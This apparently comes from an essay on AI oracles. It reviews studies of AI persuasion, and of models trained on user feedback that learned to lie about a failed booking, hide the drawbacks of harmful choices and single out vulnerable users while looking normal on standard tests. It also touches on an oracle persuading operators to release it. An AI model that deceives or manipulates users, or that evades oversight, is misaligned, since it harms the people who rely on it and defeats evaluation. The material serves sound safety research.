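In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI model, without being told which, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Relative to that group, the AI persuaders shifted agreement by about 13 points, more than any group of human persuaders did.

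| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders.

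The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it can write. The debaters averaged 54 words and about 95 seconds per reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable factual claims per conversation, averaging about 12 instead of 37.

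This supports the idea behind the low-bandwidth oracle, that limiting what an AI can write also limits its influence. But the restricted AI still shifted opinions by nearly 10 points. The experiment did not test an AI that can only choose from a short list of answers, which is a far tighter restriction.

Participants were poor at noticing false claims. Whether they felt that the persuader had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. An oracle's readers may therefore be unable to protect themselves by judging how truthful an answer sounds.

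The fourth experiment measured an action: participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking with either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence. The sums were small, and the researchers note earlier evidence that effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated.

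Most of the change in opinion faded. In September 2026, the team resurveyed 2,782 people who had discussed policies 5 to 10 months earlier. The AI's effect in that group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An AI conversation also had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. Lasting change would matter for an oracle that wanted to shape public opinion, but an oracle could cause a bank run even if depositors believed its forecast for only a few days.

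#### A single answer instead of a conversation

In an earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Some participants read one 200-word message instead of having a conversation, which is closer to how an oracle is used, since it usually gives one answer. Conversations were more persuasive than messages by 41% (2.9 points) for GPT-4o and 52% (3.6 points) for GPT-4.5, which implies that a single message shifted opinions by about 7 points with either model.

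In both studies, the researchers told the models to persuade people, and the participants were paid volunteers. The results show that AI text written to persuade can change opinions and small donations, but not that a model asked an ordinary question would try to persuade anyone. They also provide little evidence about the pessimistic assumption in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that some answer could get an oracle released, because changing a stranger's view of a policy is much easier than persuading a trained operator to break a rule.

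### What models learn from people's reactions

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training a model to win people's approval could make it manipulative. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, on ratings from users simulated by other language models.

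In one setting, the model had to book a ticket, but its booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped this lie, but the trained model began to discourage users from booking at all.

Another setting was closer to an oracle's situation. A simulated user asked whether to try something harmful, acted on the advice, and rated the conversation after seeing the result. The designers made the harmful choice pleasant in the short term, so it led to better ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to choose the harmful option. Its reward therefore depended on what users did after reading its answers. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the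 setup was unrealistic.

In another test, only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and behaved normally with everyone else. Scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language often changed little, so an average score across all users could miss the problem.

The study by Williams and colleagues had no human participants. They cite a user study by Wen and others from the same year, in which training on evaluators' feedback led models to mislead people about factual and coding answers.

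#### Choosing replies for their effect on beliefs

In the 2025 persuasion study, real people talked with a language model whose replies were selected for influence. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, a program that predicted how much each possible reply would change a participant's belief. At every turn, the language model wrote at least 12 replies and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive, without changing the language model itself.

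This increased the average shift in opinion by 2.3 points for open-source models and by 0.6 points for leading commercial ones. For the smallest model, the shift rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching one version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations produced no significant gain. Across the study, methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

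Searching among possible answers can therefore increase influence even when the system that writes them has no plan of its own. However, this program selected for agreement with an assigned position. An oracle scored on accuracy would benefit from changing a belief only if the change improved its forecast score.

#### A test on a public chatbot

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the hearts, called "Love Reactions", that users of Meta's chatbot attached to about 1 in 1,000 messages. The researchers trained a program to predict these reactions, then trained a language model to write replies that would score well on predicted reactions, helpfulness and safety.

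A test on the public service compared three versions of the model, with at least a million prompts for each. Giving the predicted reaction a small weight in training increased the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a larger weight increased it by 28%. At the usual rate, the larger increase would mean about 3 more hearts per 10,000 messages. Greater weight on hearts also reduced the model's scores for helpfulness and safety.

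The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. With too much emphasis on hearts, the model also started to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often gave hearts at the end of a friendly conversation, so a warm goodbye could get one without improving the answer.

This is evidence from a deployed system that training a model on people's reactions can teach it to elicit those reactions. The study did not measure whether the model changed what users believed or decided. A needless goodbye is much less serious than a false claim about a booking.

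Han and colleagues also suggest using their program to block the release of any new model predicted to earn fewer hearts. The program's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in users' reactions across ten earlier versions. Blocking releases this way would select between models by their effect on people even if nobody trained the models on hearts, which Bengio's rule of consequence-invariant training forbids.

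### The missing experiment

None of these studies reports a deployed model that chose its forecasts to make them come true, and no experiment among them has people read forecasts from a process that selects answers for their effects.

| Study | Human participants or records | Forecasts | Selection for effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westwood and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perdomo and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
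| van Amsterdam and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | No | Models had instructions to persuade |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Williams and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| Han and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |

Such a case could be hard to recognise outside an experiment, because a self-fulfilling forecast looks accurate and the forecaster has no record of what would have happened without it. Randomly withholding some forecasts, as Armstrong's erasures do, would provide that comparison. If a forecast raised a student's chance of graduating from 80% to 85%, a school system that withheld 1 forecast in 20 would need about 10,500 forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

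That comparison would measure only influence. To test for selection, researchers could train one forecaster on outcomes that followed its published forecasts and another only on outcomes that followed withheld ones, then give both the same new cases. If only the first forecaster then published forecasts that improved its score by changing what people did, the experiment would show, with real readers, the effect predicted in the arguments about oracles.
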